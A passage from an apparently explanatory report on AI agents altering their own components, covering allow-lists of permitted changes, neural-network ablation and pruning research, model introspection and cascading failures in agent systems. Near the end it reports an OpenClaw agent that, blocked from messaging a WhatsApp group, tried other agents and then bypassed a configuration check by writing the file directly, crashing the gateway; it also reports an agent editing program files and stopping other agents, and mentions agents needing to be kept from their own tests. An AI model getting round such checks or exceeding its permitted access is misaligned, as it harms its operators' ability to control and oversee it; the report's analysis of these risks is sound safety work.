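Some of the settings on the new list are vital. The list permits narrow changes to prompts, to the model and to mention gating, which determines whether the assistant answers every message in a group chat or only those that mention it. The assistant can't do its task without a model, and a different prompt can change how it behaves. OpenClaw's developers decided to let agents adjust these settings, but mistakes there can still do harm. An agent that switched to a much weaker model would do its task worse and might also be less cautious.

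### Whether a complete list is possible

Critics of this approach could object, with good reason, that nobody can write a complete list of vital parts for a system that keeps changing. Eight parts can be on or off in 256 combinations, but 30 parts have more than a billion, which is too many to test. An agent that writes its own tools also adds parts that no analyst has seen, and a new tool may depend on a file that was dispensable last week.

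The objection also applies to functions, because some can be left out of the analysis. In Irregular's test, the agent that retrained its own model disabled nothing, and its repair served the task. But the new model could reveal private data, which counts as a failure in the analysis only if someone has listed confidentiality as a function. Dividing the system into smaller pieces does not help either. The model counts as one part here, but researchers can also remove pieces from inside a model, and counting those pieces as parts makes the number of combinations far larger.

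An operator can limit changes without a complete list of vital parts. A list of permitted changes can be short and still protect parts that are added later, because anything not on the list stays forbidden. OpenClaw's developers now have to judge only the few changes they want to allow, instead of recognising every dangerous setting.

This reply reduces the analysis needed but doesn't remove it. Two permitted changes can be harmless separately but harmful together, such as switching off the memory store and switching off file search. The list therefore also needs conditions on which changes can be combined, and writing them requires some knowledge of the cut sets, at least for the parts the agent may change. That is a much smaller job than analysing the whole system.

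The list is also likely to grow. A refusal annoys a user immediately, while its benefit may never be visible, so developers will feel more pressure to add entries than to remove them. After enough additions, the list may permit nearly everything. An operator can resist this by requiring a reason for each new entry and rechecking the three functions before adding it.

The reply works best for settings, where each change has a name and a limited range of values. It works much less well for agents that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. A list entry such as "may edit its own code" permits almost any change. Listing every acceptable edit in advance would defeat the purpose of such an agent, which is to find edits that its developers didn't think of.

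For these agents, it makes more sense to specify which functions must keep working than to list vital parts, and to test those functions after every change. A list of parts would be out of date if the agent replaced the monitor with a different program, merged the alert channel into the gateway or renamed every file. The operator could still send a fake problem and see whether a person hears about it. The operator has to block the agent's access to these tests. The tests also cover only the problems that someone has thought to stage, so the agent's changes could still damage an untested function.

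## Which parts of a neural network can be removed

Irregular's agent retrained the model it ran on, and an agent short of memory might delete some of its model's weights or switch to a smaller model. An agent that rewrites its own code has file names and comments to go by, but a model's billions of weights have no labels showing which ones the model needs for arithmetic or which it could lose. Finding out usually means removing some and seeing what changes.

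Researchers have run many experiments that remove parts of a neural network. The researchers chose what to remove, so the results show how models respond to damage but not what agents would do to themselves.

### Layers, heads and weights

A language model splits text into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, often 32 of them in a model with seven or eight billion weights. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it:

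x<sub>ℓ+1</sub> = x<sub>ℓ</sub> + f<sub>ℓ</sub>(x<sub>ℓ</sub>)

Here x<sub>ℓ</sub> is the list that enters layer ℓ, and f<sub>ℓ</sub> is the layer's calculation. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token.

Most layers have two halves. The first contains attention heads, which work in parallel and bring in information from earlier tokens. The second processes each token separately. Both halves multiply each token's list of numbers by weights.

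Each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, so if a layer is removed, the list still reaches the end and the model still runs. But the later layers then receive an input that didn't occur in training.

Ablation means removing part of a network and measuring the effect. A researcher can set a weight to zero, skip a layer, or replace a layer's output with something irrelevant. Pruning removes parts permanently, and engineers use it to make models smaller and cheaper.

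### One weight among billions

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero, which made the model produce gibberish. The table gives the model's average accuracy on seven sets of questions and its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones.

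| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so ranking weights by size wouldn't have identified it. Yu and colleagues found it by running one prompt through the model and looking for a spike in its internal values. The super weight multiplies an input that is already large, which produces an enormous value at one position in the layer's output. Later layers pass this value along almost unchanged, and it lowers the probability of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model's top prediction was "cold", at 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

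When the researchers removed the weight but restored the spike by hand, average accuracy recovered only to 50.1%, so losing the spike explains less than half of the drop.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in five of the models, and the largest weights in the other five. The table shows the accuracy of five of the ten models on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four options each.

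| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 known super weights | 13.1 to 47,951 | 60.6% to 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 known super weights | 9.6 to 42,024 | 73.3% to 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 known super weights | 7.4 to infinity | 80.8% to 25.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 largest weights | No change | No change |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 largest weights | No change | 76.8% to 76.8% |

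The collapse at the known positions is a solid replication. Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that super weights don't occur in all language models, but their experiment can't establish this because they never looked for spikes in the five unaffected models. A very large weight may be dispensable. Zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no effect, even though they are larger than those in OLMo-1B.

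In the table, OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, even though its perplexity showed that the model was severely damaged. An agent that checked its edit with a multiple-choice test would have noticed some damage but badly underestimated it.

Knowing which weights matter doesn't tell an agent how to improve them either. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the top-ranked weights of OLMo-1B, varying the number from 100 to 8,192, and kept the rest fixed. Accuracy fell to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. When they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.2%. They ran this comparison only once, but the gap is far too large to put down to luck. They suggest that the important weights and their neighbours depend closely on each other, so changing the important ones alone disrupts how they function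 together.

Many newer models use a structure called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks, or experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a handful of critical experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 led to repetitive output and a loss of reasoning ability.

An agent that switches to another model needs a new list of super weights, because their locations differ between models. Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B, for example, have them in different layers and positions. Yu and colleagues found that the chat versions of two models kept their super weights in the same places as the original versions, so an agent that fine-tunes its model might be able to keep using the same list.

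### Removing whole layers

It seems odd that a model can fail without one weight and yet survive the loss of several billion, but it can. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed entire blocks of layers from models with between 2.7 and 70 billion weights. They reasoned that if a block's output is nearly the same as its input, the block isn't doing much. Their method was as follows:

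1. Choose how many layers to remove, *n*.
2. Run ordinary text through the model and measure the angle between the list entering each layer and the list *n* layers later.
3. Remove the block with the smallest angle and connect the layers on either side of it.
4. If necessary, train the model briefly to repair the join, which the researchers call healing.

The researchers tested the shortened models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed about 45 to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, so it could lose nearly 40 before its score dropped.

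This pattern would be dangerous for an agent that shrinks its model a little at a time, because each cut would look harmless on MMLU until one ruined the model. A better warning sign is how well the model predicts ordinary text, because in the healed models this got gradually worse with every cut.

The deeper layers were usually the easiest to remove, except for the last one, which almost every model needed. Gromov and colleagues found that, after healing, removing the deepest layers but keeping the last worked about as well as choosing layers by measuring angles. Without healing, this simpler method did serious damage even when it removed few layers.

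How much can be removed still varies a lot between models, and nobody can predict it well. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared eight models and found that those with a low "effective depth" for their number of layers tolerated more cuts, though it calls the result suggestive. The same measure was worse than an established one for choosing which layers to cut. An agent might therefore learn that its model has layers to spare, but not which ones.

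### Skills that disappear first

Gromov and colleagues found one exception: scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell as soon as they removed any layers. They suggested that the early layers hold most of the knowledge and the deeper ones do more of the reasoning.

Later work supports the exception. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned them on answers that the intact models had written. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write the answer, such as solving a problem or producing code.

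They then gave the pruned models every advantage, by retraining all the remaining weights on GSM8K's own practice problems:

| Model | GSM8K score before pruning | Best score after pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Shrestha and colleagues don't rule out that more training could close the gap. But they also tested a released model that had lost half its layers and then been trained on about 94 billion more tokens, and it scored only about half as high as the original on the same problems.

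Removing one layer at a time shows more clearly which abilities are lost. Llama failed at sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 without certain layers near the middle, even when it had to produce only the first token of the answer. Without layer 23, Qwen2.5-7B often failed to close its brackets when it wrote code. Mistral without layer 24 gave valid answers and then rambled, which didn't lower its score. News summaries mostly stayed as good as before. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports equally uneven damage in the newer Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy on GSM8K dropped by more than 50 percentage points after the most damaging single-layer removals.

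An invoice assistant with such a gap would add up the invoices wrongly but might still sort the mail correctly and summarise a contract well.

Removing weights can also harm some languages and question formats more than others. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of the individual weights of Qwen3-8B, scattered throughout the model, and tested it on the same questions before and after. When the model had to write its own answers, accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. They also looked at questions the original model could answer both in its own words and by choosing from a list. For 39% of these in Swahili and 12% in English, the pruned model could still pick the right answer from the list but no longer gave it in its own words.

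In most of these cases the knowledge was still in the model. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the pruned model answered "the 15th century" instead of "Around 1427", but the first token of the correct answer was still its third choice. Across all the questions, the share it answered correctly at the first attempt fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, while the share it got right at least once in ten attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. This suggests that the model could be repaired, but the assistant makes each payment only once, so the drop in first-attempt accuracy matters more for payments. In smaller Qwen models, Wen and colleagues more often found that the ability to recognise the answer was lost as well.

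Pruning and fine-tuning can also damage a model's safety behaviour while its ordinary scores hold.

### Layers that make up for a loss

Another weakness of ablation is that the rest of the model may respond to the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind study of this response in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model. The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output for an unrelated prompt and measured how far the score of the model's original answer fell.

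Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer adds to the answer's score. The total effect is how far the score falls when the layer is removed and the later layers can react. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it.

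Later layers made up for the loss in two ways. First, some contributed more than usual. When the researchers disabled the attention half of layer 18, for example, the attention half of layer 20 contributed more. Second, some late layers normally lower the leading answer's score, and they lowered it less when it had already dropped. For layers in the middle of the model, the two effects together restored about 70% of the loss. If a layer contributed 10 points, removing it would lower the score by only about 3.

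McGrath and colleagues use a small formula to show why a result of zero is hard to interpret. Suppose a part produces *x*, which normally equals its input *u*, and a later part adds *f*, so that the output is:

y = x + f

If *f* is always −*x*, the later part cancels whatever the first part does, and the output is 0 with or without the first part. If *f* is instead 0 when the first part works and *u* when it doesn't, the later part is a substitute, and the output is *u* either way. Ablating the first part doesn't change the output in either case, even though the first part contributes nothing to the output when it is cancelled and produces all of it when the later part is a substitute.

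If only the next answer matters, an agent could remove the part in either case. But removing the substitute later would cause a failure, as with the assistant's memory store and file search. The operator at least knows that file search exists. Nothing in a model's files identifies layer 20 as the backup for layer 18, so an agent that tested each layer separately might list both for deletion.

The 70% figure comes from one older model and one kind of question, so it may not hold for current models or longer tasks. Nobody designed this compensation, and its cause is uncertain. Some earlier researchers thought it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without it.

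More recent work has found that layers adjust to each other even when nothing is removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the list. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. When the researchers made one layer's contribution stronger or weaker, the strength of the next layer's correction changed to match. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

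Patrawala and colleagues think that a layer produces several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit. If so, a layer may be useful because it removes features. Deleting that layer would leave the previous layer's errors in place, and an agent that judged layers by how much information they add would probably not foresee this.

### Whether a model can judge its own parts

An agent could skip much of this testing if its model could identify which of its own parts mattered. Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly addressed the narrower question of whether a model can report its internal state, meaning the numbers it computes while it answers.

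*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a strict standard for a model's reports about its own internal state. The report must be accurate and must depend on the state, so that a different state would lead to a different report. The model must also not infer the state from text it has already written, and it must register the state internally before putting it into words. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer doesn't meet this standard, because it may have learned the phrase in training. Many self-reports fail the accuracy requirement.

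*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether a model could report changes to its internal numbers. The researchers altered these numbers but left the visible text unchanged, which rules out some of the easier explanations because the text gave no clue. They checked whether the model reported the alteration and its position, and found internal components that influence both parts of the report. This is fairly good evidence that some reports depend on the internal state. However, the position appears to be a place in the text rather than a layer or a weight.

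Other results are less encouraging, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. In one study it covers, a model learned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, apparently using information that its behaviour alone didn't reveal. In another, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Models have also used hints planted in a prompt without mentioning them in most of their written reasoning.

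Some studies have trained models to describe their own internal numbers, and found that a model describes its own better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this follows from how the models are built, because a model already works with its own numerical code, while another model would first have to learn to translate it. This objection matters a good deal for whether models introspect, but less to an operator, who can use an accurate report whatever makes it accurate.

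The bigger problem for an operator is that a model could describe its present state perfectly and still fail to identify which of its weights are important. The state exists while the model is answering, but a weight's importance depends on what would happen without it, including on prompts the model may not have seen yet and after any compensation by later layers. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model with real access to its own state should describe it better than another model that sees the same prompt and output. To adapt this comparison to parts, a researcher could damage one layer, ask both models which one it was, and see whether the damaged model guesses more accurately.

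Repairing a part is harder still, and the best evidence so far comes from models using tools rather than introspection. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the 27-billion-weight model found the damaged matrix in a copy of itself by writing code to inspect the weights. It also altered 19 healthy matrices, and those changes accounted for most of the accuracy loss that remained after the repair.

Models are quickly getting better at a related skill, writing the weights of another network directly. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports how well such networks play simple video games. On Breakout, the network written by Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, scored 3.4, and the one written by GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 456.9. A network trained in the ordinary way for 500 million steps scored 25.3. On Seaquest, however, Astra's network scored 25.5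 and the trained one scored 88.9. Building a network for a known purpose is probably much easier than working out what billions of existing weights do, but the trend suggests that agents may soon be able to make far more ambitious edits to their models than Fan and colleagues' agents did.

An agent that changes its own weights needs an intact model to check the result. If it zeroes a super weight in the model it is running on, that model can no longer write a sentence, so the agent can't use it to detect the mistake.

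## How the loss of one part spreads to others

When an agent ruins its own model, its tools stop receiving commands, and nothing in the agent can work out what went wrong. This is a cascading failure, in which the loss of one part causes the loss of others, which may cause further losses.

In the eight-part assistant, a loss can spread in five ways:

1. A part stops because it needs one that has failed. If the gateway stops, so does the alert channel.
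2. The remaining parts take over the lost part's work and can't cope. If the memory store fails, file search may receive more queries than it can handle.
3. The failure also removes the means of repairing it. If the assistant edits its own configuration through the gateway, it can't correct an edit that stops the gateway.
4. A restart brings the fault back, as when the supervisor keeps starting the gateway from the same malformed file.
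5. Nobody notices the loss until another part fails. A monitor that stopped in March does no visible harm until the assistant makes a wrong payment in June.

Most of the incidents below involve more than one of these.

### Parts that need the failed part

Losing the gateway stops five other parts of the assistant from doing their work: the model, the memory store, file search, the monitor and the alert channel. Losing the alert channel stops only the monitor, and losing any of the other six parts doesn't immediately stop any others.

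For a system too large to trace in this way, a branching model gives a rough estimate. Suppose each failure directly causes *R* further failures on average. The first failure then causes *R* more, those cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The expected total is 2 if *R* is 0.5 and 10 if *R* is 0.9. A small reduction in *R* matters most when *R* is close to 1. For example, reducing it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected total to 5. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade may continue until no parts are left to fail.

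At *R* = 0.9, most cascades have fewer than ten failures, but a few very large ones raise the average to ten. If the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, about 41% of first failures cause no others. An operator who has seen three crashes in a row with no further failures has only weak evidence that the system is safe, because this would happen about 7% of the time even at *R* = 0.9.

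The formula also works badly for small systems with one central part. In the assistant, the gateway directly stops five parts, the alert channel stops one and the others stop none, so *R* averages 6/8, or 0.75. The formula predicts a total of four failures, but the true average is 1.75 if each part is equally likely to fail first. It overestimates because it assumes that the parts a failure stops have as many dependents as any other part, while the parts that stop with the gateway have almost none. It's better to trace the dependencies directly when there are few enough of them.

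Parts can also depend on each other because they share a process. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* points out that Visual Studio Code runs all its extensions in one process and can't unload the code of just one. Of its 100 most-installed extensions, 87 contain code, so removing any of those 87 means restarting the process, which interrupts all the others. An agent that removes one tool from a similar harness would briefly disable its other tools too.

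*Killing My Agents in the Name of Self-Improvement* (2026), a draft blog post, describes how the loss of one agent cut off two others. The owner ran all three on one OpenClaw gateway, and one of them, Wadsworth, passed messages to the other two. The owner switched Wadsworth to a newer model. The model's name in the configuration was correct, but the provider's service was unavailable. The first fallback model was overloaded, and the second, which ran on the owner's gaming PC, couldn't use tools because a connection setting was wrong. Wadsworth couldn't start, so nobody could reach the other two agents, although the draft doesn't report any fault in them. Everything worked again after the owner restored the old model.

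A person made this change, and the draft is the only evidence for it. The details are believable, though, and show why three models for one job can offer less protection than they seem to. The first two apparently relied on the same cloud service, and the third had never been needed, so nobody had noticed it had a fault.

### Work that moves to the remaining parts

Suppose the firm now runs five copies of the assistant. Each handles 18 invoices an hour and could handle 24, so the total is 90 invoices an hour. If one copy stops, the other four must handle 22.5 each, which is just within their limit. If two stop, the remaining three must handle 30 each, which is over their limit, so they fail too.

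In general, suppose *n* workers share the work equally, each has capacity *c*, and each is busy for a fraction *u* of that capacity. If *k* of them stop, each of the others has to handle:

n × u × c / (n − k)

If *k* of *n* equally busy copies fail and the rest take over their work, the remaining copies stay within capacity only if *k* is at most *n*(1 − *u*), where *u* is the fraction of capacity in use before the failure. Five copies running at 18/24, or 75%, of capacity can lose one, because 5 × 0.25 is 1.25. Twenty copies at the same load could lose five, but five copies running at 90% of capacity couldn't lose any.

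A trial can easily miss this limit. If an agent turned off one of the five copies to save money, it would find that the firm still processed every invoice and that the remaining copies were using 94% of their capacity instead of 75%. This would look like an improvement, even though the next ordinary crash would now stop all the copies.

Retries lower the limit. If one request in ten takes too long and the sender tries again, each of the four remaining copies has to handle 24.75 requests. That overloads them, even though only one copy has failed and nobody has sent any new invoices.

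After a complete collapse, restarting the copies one at a time may not help. The first copy restarted would receive all 90 invoices an hour and fail again. The firm has to restart at least four together or hold back some of the work.

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), studied overload in much larger networks, such as power grids and the internet. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic at each step along the shortest path between them. A node's load *L* is the number of shortest paths that run through it, and its capacity is:

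C = (1 + α) × L

A node's tolerance α is its spare capacity as a fraction of its normal load. The five copies of the assistant each have a tolerance of a third, since their capacity is 24 and their normal load is 18. When a node fails, traffic takes new shortest paths. Any node whose load then exceeds its capacity also fails, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

Motter and Lai ran this model on networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more connections than the rest. With a tolerance of 0.2, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. Removing a node at random usually had very little effect. Even when every node could handle twice its normal load, removing a heavily loaded one reduced the largest connected group by more than 20%. In a network where every node had exactly three links, no cascade occurred even at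 a tolerance of 0.05.

They found the same contrast on a map of the western United States power grid. Removing one heavily loaded node left less than half the grid connected, even at a tolerance of 1. Random removals didn't cause large cascades.

When an agent disables its own parts, its choice may resemble one of Motter and Lai's attacks more than a random failure. An agent short of memory may stop the largest process, and an agent cutting costs may turn off the most expensive service. Those are often the busiest parts. A good record of surviving accidental crashes is therefore weak evidence that an agent would survive switching off parts it chose itself.

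Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for software agents. A failed node in the model never returns, whereas a supervisor may restart a process within seconds. Overloaded software often slows down before it fails, and the delay can cause retries that add to the load, while the model's total traffic never grows like this. Software also can't send work along any available path. If the memory store fails, its queries go to file search because someone configured that fallback, and no other part can take them. The model's percentages don't apply to an agent, but its advice to look for heavily loaded parts does.

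### Systems that need each other

The supervisor doesn't depend on anything inside the assistant, so it survives the loss of any other part. When two systems depend on each other, the loss of either can disable the other. For example, a power station may need a computer network to control it, while the network needs electricity from the station.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, a preprint of work they published in 2010, analysed two networks in which each node needs one partner in the other network. The cascade proceeds as follows:

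1. Some randomly chosen nodes in network A fail.
2. Their partners in network B fail.
3. The losses break each network into separate clusters, and any node outside the main cluster stops working.
4. The partners of those nodes fail too, which may break up the other network further.
5. The process repeats until the two networks have a common set of working nodes or until almost nothing is left.

For networks with random connections, Buldyrev and colleagues calculated how many connections per node the system needs to survive. A single network needs an average of more than 1. Two interdependent networks need about 2.46. (The paper's abstract gives 2.445, but its equations give 2.4554.)

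If nodes have an average of four connections, a single network keeps a main cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes. For two interdependent networks, the same equations give a limit of about 39%. Interdependent networks also collapse suddenly. About 37% of the nodes still work after an initial loss of 38%, but almost none do after a loss of 39%. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, also describes single networks as declining gradually and interdependent networks as collapsing abruptly.

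Hubs, the few highly connected nodes in some networks, also give less protection when two networks depend on each other. A single network with hubs survives random failures well because most failures miss the hubs. In two interdependent networks, a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has very few connections, and the hub fails when that node drops out.

These results don't give a percentage of parts that an agent can safely lose either. The calculations are exact only for extremely large networks, and the assistant has eight parts. Its parts don't each have one randomly chosen partner, and some have substitutes. Small groups of software parts can also work while cut off from the rest, as a supervisor does when it restarts a gateway.

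The finding about mutual dependence transfers best. Suppose the firm sets up a second assistant to repair the first, but the second receives its instructions through a mail service that the first one runs. Each works well while the other does. If the first fails, the mail service fails with it, and the second never receives the instruction to repair it.

### Losing the means of repair

An agent can make the same mistake during a repair. Cai (2026), in *Gateway Restart Behavior*, describes a damaged database of background tasks in OpenClaw that could be repaired only while the gateway was offline. An agent in a chat session running through the gateway couldn't supervise this repair, because the session would disappear at the first step. Cai, who wrote the post with help from an OpenClaw agent, presents this as a lesson from the incident and doesn't report that an agent stranded itself this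 way.

A much larger example is the outage of 4 October 2021, which took down Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram for about six hours. According to Facebook's account, published the next day, it began during routine maintenance on the private network that connects the company's data centres. An engineer ran a command to check how much capacity was available, and it disconnected all the data centres. An auditing program should have blocked the command but didn't because of a bug.

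The next failure came from a safety measure. Facebook's name servers, which translate a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address, announce to the rest of the internet how to reach them. If a name server can't reach the data centres, it withdraws its announcement. This works well when the fault is in one server's own connection, because users can reach another server instead. But when the name servers lost contact with all the data centres, they all withdrew their announcements at once, and nobody could find them even though they were still running.

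Facebook's engineers then found that they couldn't reach the data centres remotely either. Many of their internal tools also relied on the missing name servers. The company sent people to the buildings, where security measures slowed them down. After restoring the network, the engineers brought services back gradually, because a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes and a large jump in electricity use.

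No AI agent was involved in the outage. The evidence is very good by the standards of outages, because the company had the internal records and outside network operators saw the announcements disappear. The outage combined at least three of the five mechanisms. Dependent parts stopped, the repair tools failed with them, and a careless restart could have overloaded the parts that had just recovered.

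The rule that the assistant may pay invoices only while its monitor is working could fail in the same way. If all five copies use the same monitor and it crashes, all payments stop. The firm may well prefer this to unmonitored payments, but it should make sure that people can restart the monitor without using one of the copies.

### Restarts that repeat the fault

A restart often fixes a process that has run out of memory or got stuck, but it doesn't fix a fault in the files the process reads or in the task it resumes.

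SynapseAI's *Bug* (2026) summarises a report about an OpenClaw agent that was setting up a connection to a model provider, such as the Chinese company Zhipu. The sequence was:

1. The agent receives the request and writes the new settings to the configuration.
2. The change causes the gateway to restart.
3. The restart stops the agent before it has finished handling the request.
4. The request is still in the queue, so the agent receives it again after the restart.
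5. The agent writes the configuration again, and the gateway restarts again.

Each step is reasonable on its own. A queue should keep a message until it has been handled, and a restart is a normal way to apply new settings. Together they form a loop because the request causes a restart, which interrupts the agent before it can complete the request. A supervisor might not detect a problem, since the gateway starts successfully every time.

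The original report is issue 44705 on OpenClaw's public bug tracker. A coding agent called Owen filed it on 13 March 2026 for a user called Kenny, so an AI agent both caused the incident and reported it. SynapseAI, a site that collects solutions to agent errors, adds that the root cause was confirmed on the tracker, but this is weak support because the site uses the same sentence about a different bug. The site's summary also doesn't explain why the second write caused a restart, when the file should already have held the new settings. The agent may have written something slightly different or requested the restart itself.

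The other entry, SynapseAI's *[Linux/systemd] Gateway restart from within agent session causes SIGTERM crash loop*, makes the general problem more credible. It covers a separate report, issue 32348, in which an agent restarts the gateway from inside its own session. The restart kills the session and often leads to repeated crashes. Neither entry gives the number of users affected.

OpenClaw has changed how it handles interrupted work. An earlier version of its *Restart recovery* describes a gateway that waits up to five minutes for running tasks before a requested restart, which would usually have let the agent finish its reply. After three unclean starts within five minutes, the gateway also leaves some optional services off at the next start. The reported loop might not have triggered this limit, because a restart to apply settings is normally clean.

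A later version of OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* describes a different approach, in which the gateway interrupts running work promptly and doesn't replay the original request when it restarts. Instead, it sends the agent one new message with instructions to check the state of any files, processes and outside actions before repeating any work. Messages the agent hadn't started on still run in order. This addresses the fourth step of the loop, but it relies on the agent to check properly. OpenClaw warns that some actions may still happen more than once, which for an invoice assistant could mean paying a supplier twice.

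*I Broke the Gateway (Twice)*, written in the first person as an OpenClaw agent, describes a bad setting that came back after someone had removed it. The agent's owner, P, asked it on Telegram to send a message to a WhatsApp group. OpenClaw keeps the two services separate, so it blocked the message. The agent twice tried to get another agent to send it, then started a subordinate agent, which had the same restriction.

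The agent then found a setting in the documentation that would allow the message. The documentation's example put the setting in the wrong place, and `config.patch` twice rejected it as invalid. The agent decided the check was too strict, so it wrote the setting directly into the file with a short program and restarted the gateway, which failed to start properly.

P ran OpenClaw's repair command, which removed the setting and restarted the gateway. The gateway ran for about three seconds, then crashed with the same error because the setting was back in the file. P then stopped the gateway completely, deleted the 11 lines by hand and started it again, and it stayed up. The agent looked up the correct place for the setting, and `config.patch` accepted it. The WhatsApp message went through.

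According to the agent, its running session still held the faulty configuration and wrote it back after the repair. That would explain why the repair lasted only when P stopped the gateway first. But the session might instead have resumed after the restart and made the same edit again. Either way, correcting the file wasn't enough while something that could overwrite it was still running.

The account is the only evidence for the incident, though the error messages and deleted lines it includes make it more convincing. It also mentions an earlier accident, on 8 February, when the same agent edited OpenClaw's program files while looking for a bug and stopped every agent on the gateway. In both cases, one agent could damage a part that others needed.

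### Losses that nobody notices

A failed gateway is hard to miss because the assistant stops answering. A failed monitor or log can go unnoticed for months.

OpenAI (2026) described such a loss on its status page. In November 2025, the company split one large service into several smaller ones. One of these lacked a setting needed to publish audit logs, which record changes such as the creation of an access key or the removal of a user. The service kept handling requests but dropped the log entries.

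OpenAI's alerts missed the problem because a second, unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring of the same logs. The company also had no alert for a fall in the number of log entries. It learned of the loss from customers and opened an incident on 19 February 2026, 81 to 110 days after the November change. Engineers deployed a fix in 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The fix didn't bring back the missing entries, which covered 18 types of event. OpenAI rebuilt some of them from other data, but for some types it could recover only the latest of several changes. The information about who had made each change was gone, so a customer investigating a suspicious access key might learn that someone had created it, but not who or from which address.

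OpenAI doesn't mention an AI agent in its account. The evidence is strong because the company had the relevant records and was admitting its own mistake. It has since added a check for unexpected drops in the number of log entries, which can detect missing entries even when the program that should have written them reports no error.

The longer a failed part goes unnoticed, the more time a second failure has to occur. Suppose an assistant makes a serious payment error once every 100 days on average, and the monitor that reports these errors has stopped. If nobody notices for 90 days, the probability that at least one error goes unreported is 1 − e<sup>−0.9</sup>, or about 59%. If somebody notices after one day, it is about 1%.

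Tests run immediately after a change can miss problems for a similar reason. Cai describes an OpenClaw update that passed every check after the restart. The agent began to time out repeatedly only after it returned to ordinary conversations and longer tasks, and Cai went back to the previous version. If an agent had deleted the old version as soon as the first checks passed, the fault would have been much harder to repair.

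### Wrong information passed between agents

A wrong answer from one part of an agent spreads differently from the loss of a part. If the memory store returns outdated bank details, for example, every part keeps running, so a supervisor that restarts failed parts has nothing to restart.

Lost parts and false information can each lead to the other. An assistant that has lost its memory store may guess at a supplier's details, and one that reads a false note saying the monitor is obsolete may delete the monitor. The security organisation OWASP covers both under "cascading failures" in its December 2025 list of ten risks for agent systems. The entry lists a false claim by a model, a malicious input, a corrupted tool and a poisoned memory among the possible starting points. It gives guidance to developers but doesn't measure how often such cascades happen.

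Experiments have mostly tested the spread of wrong information. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in groups of language-model agents and recorded which agents adopted it. They counted an agent as adopting the claim if it repeated the claim as true or reached a conclusion that depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it.

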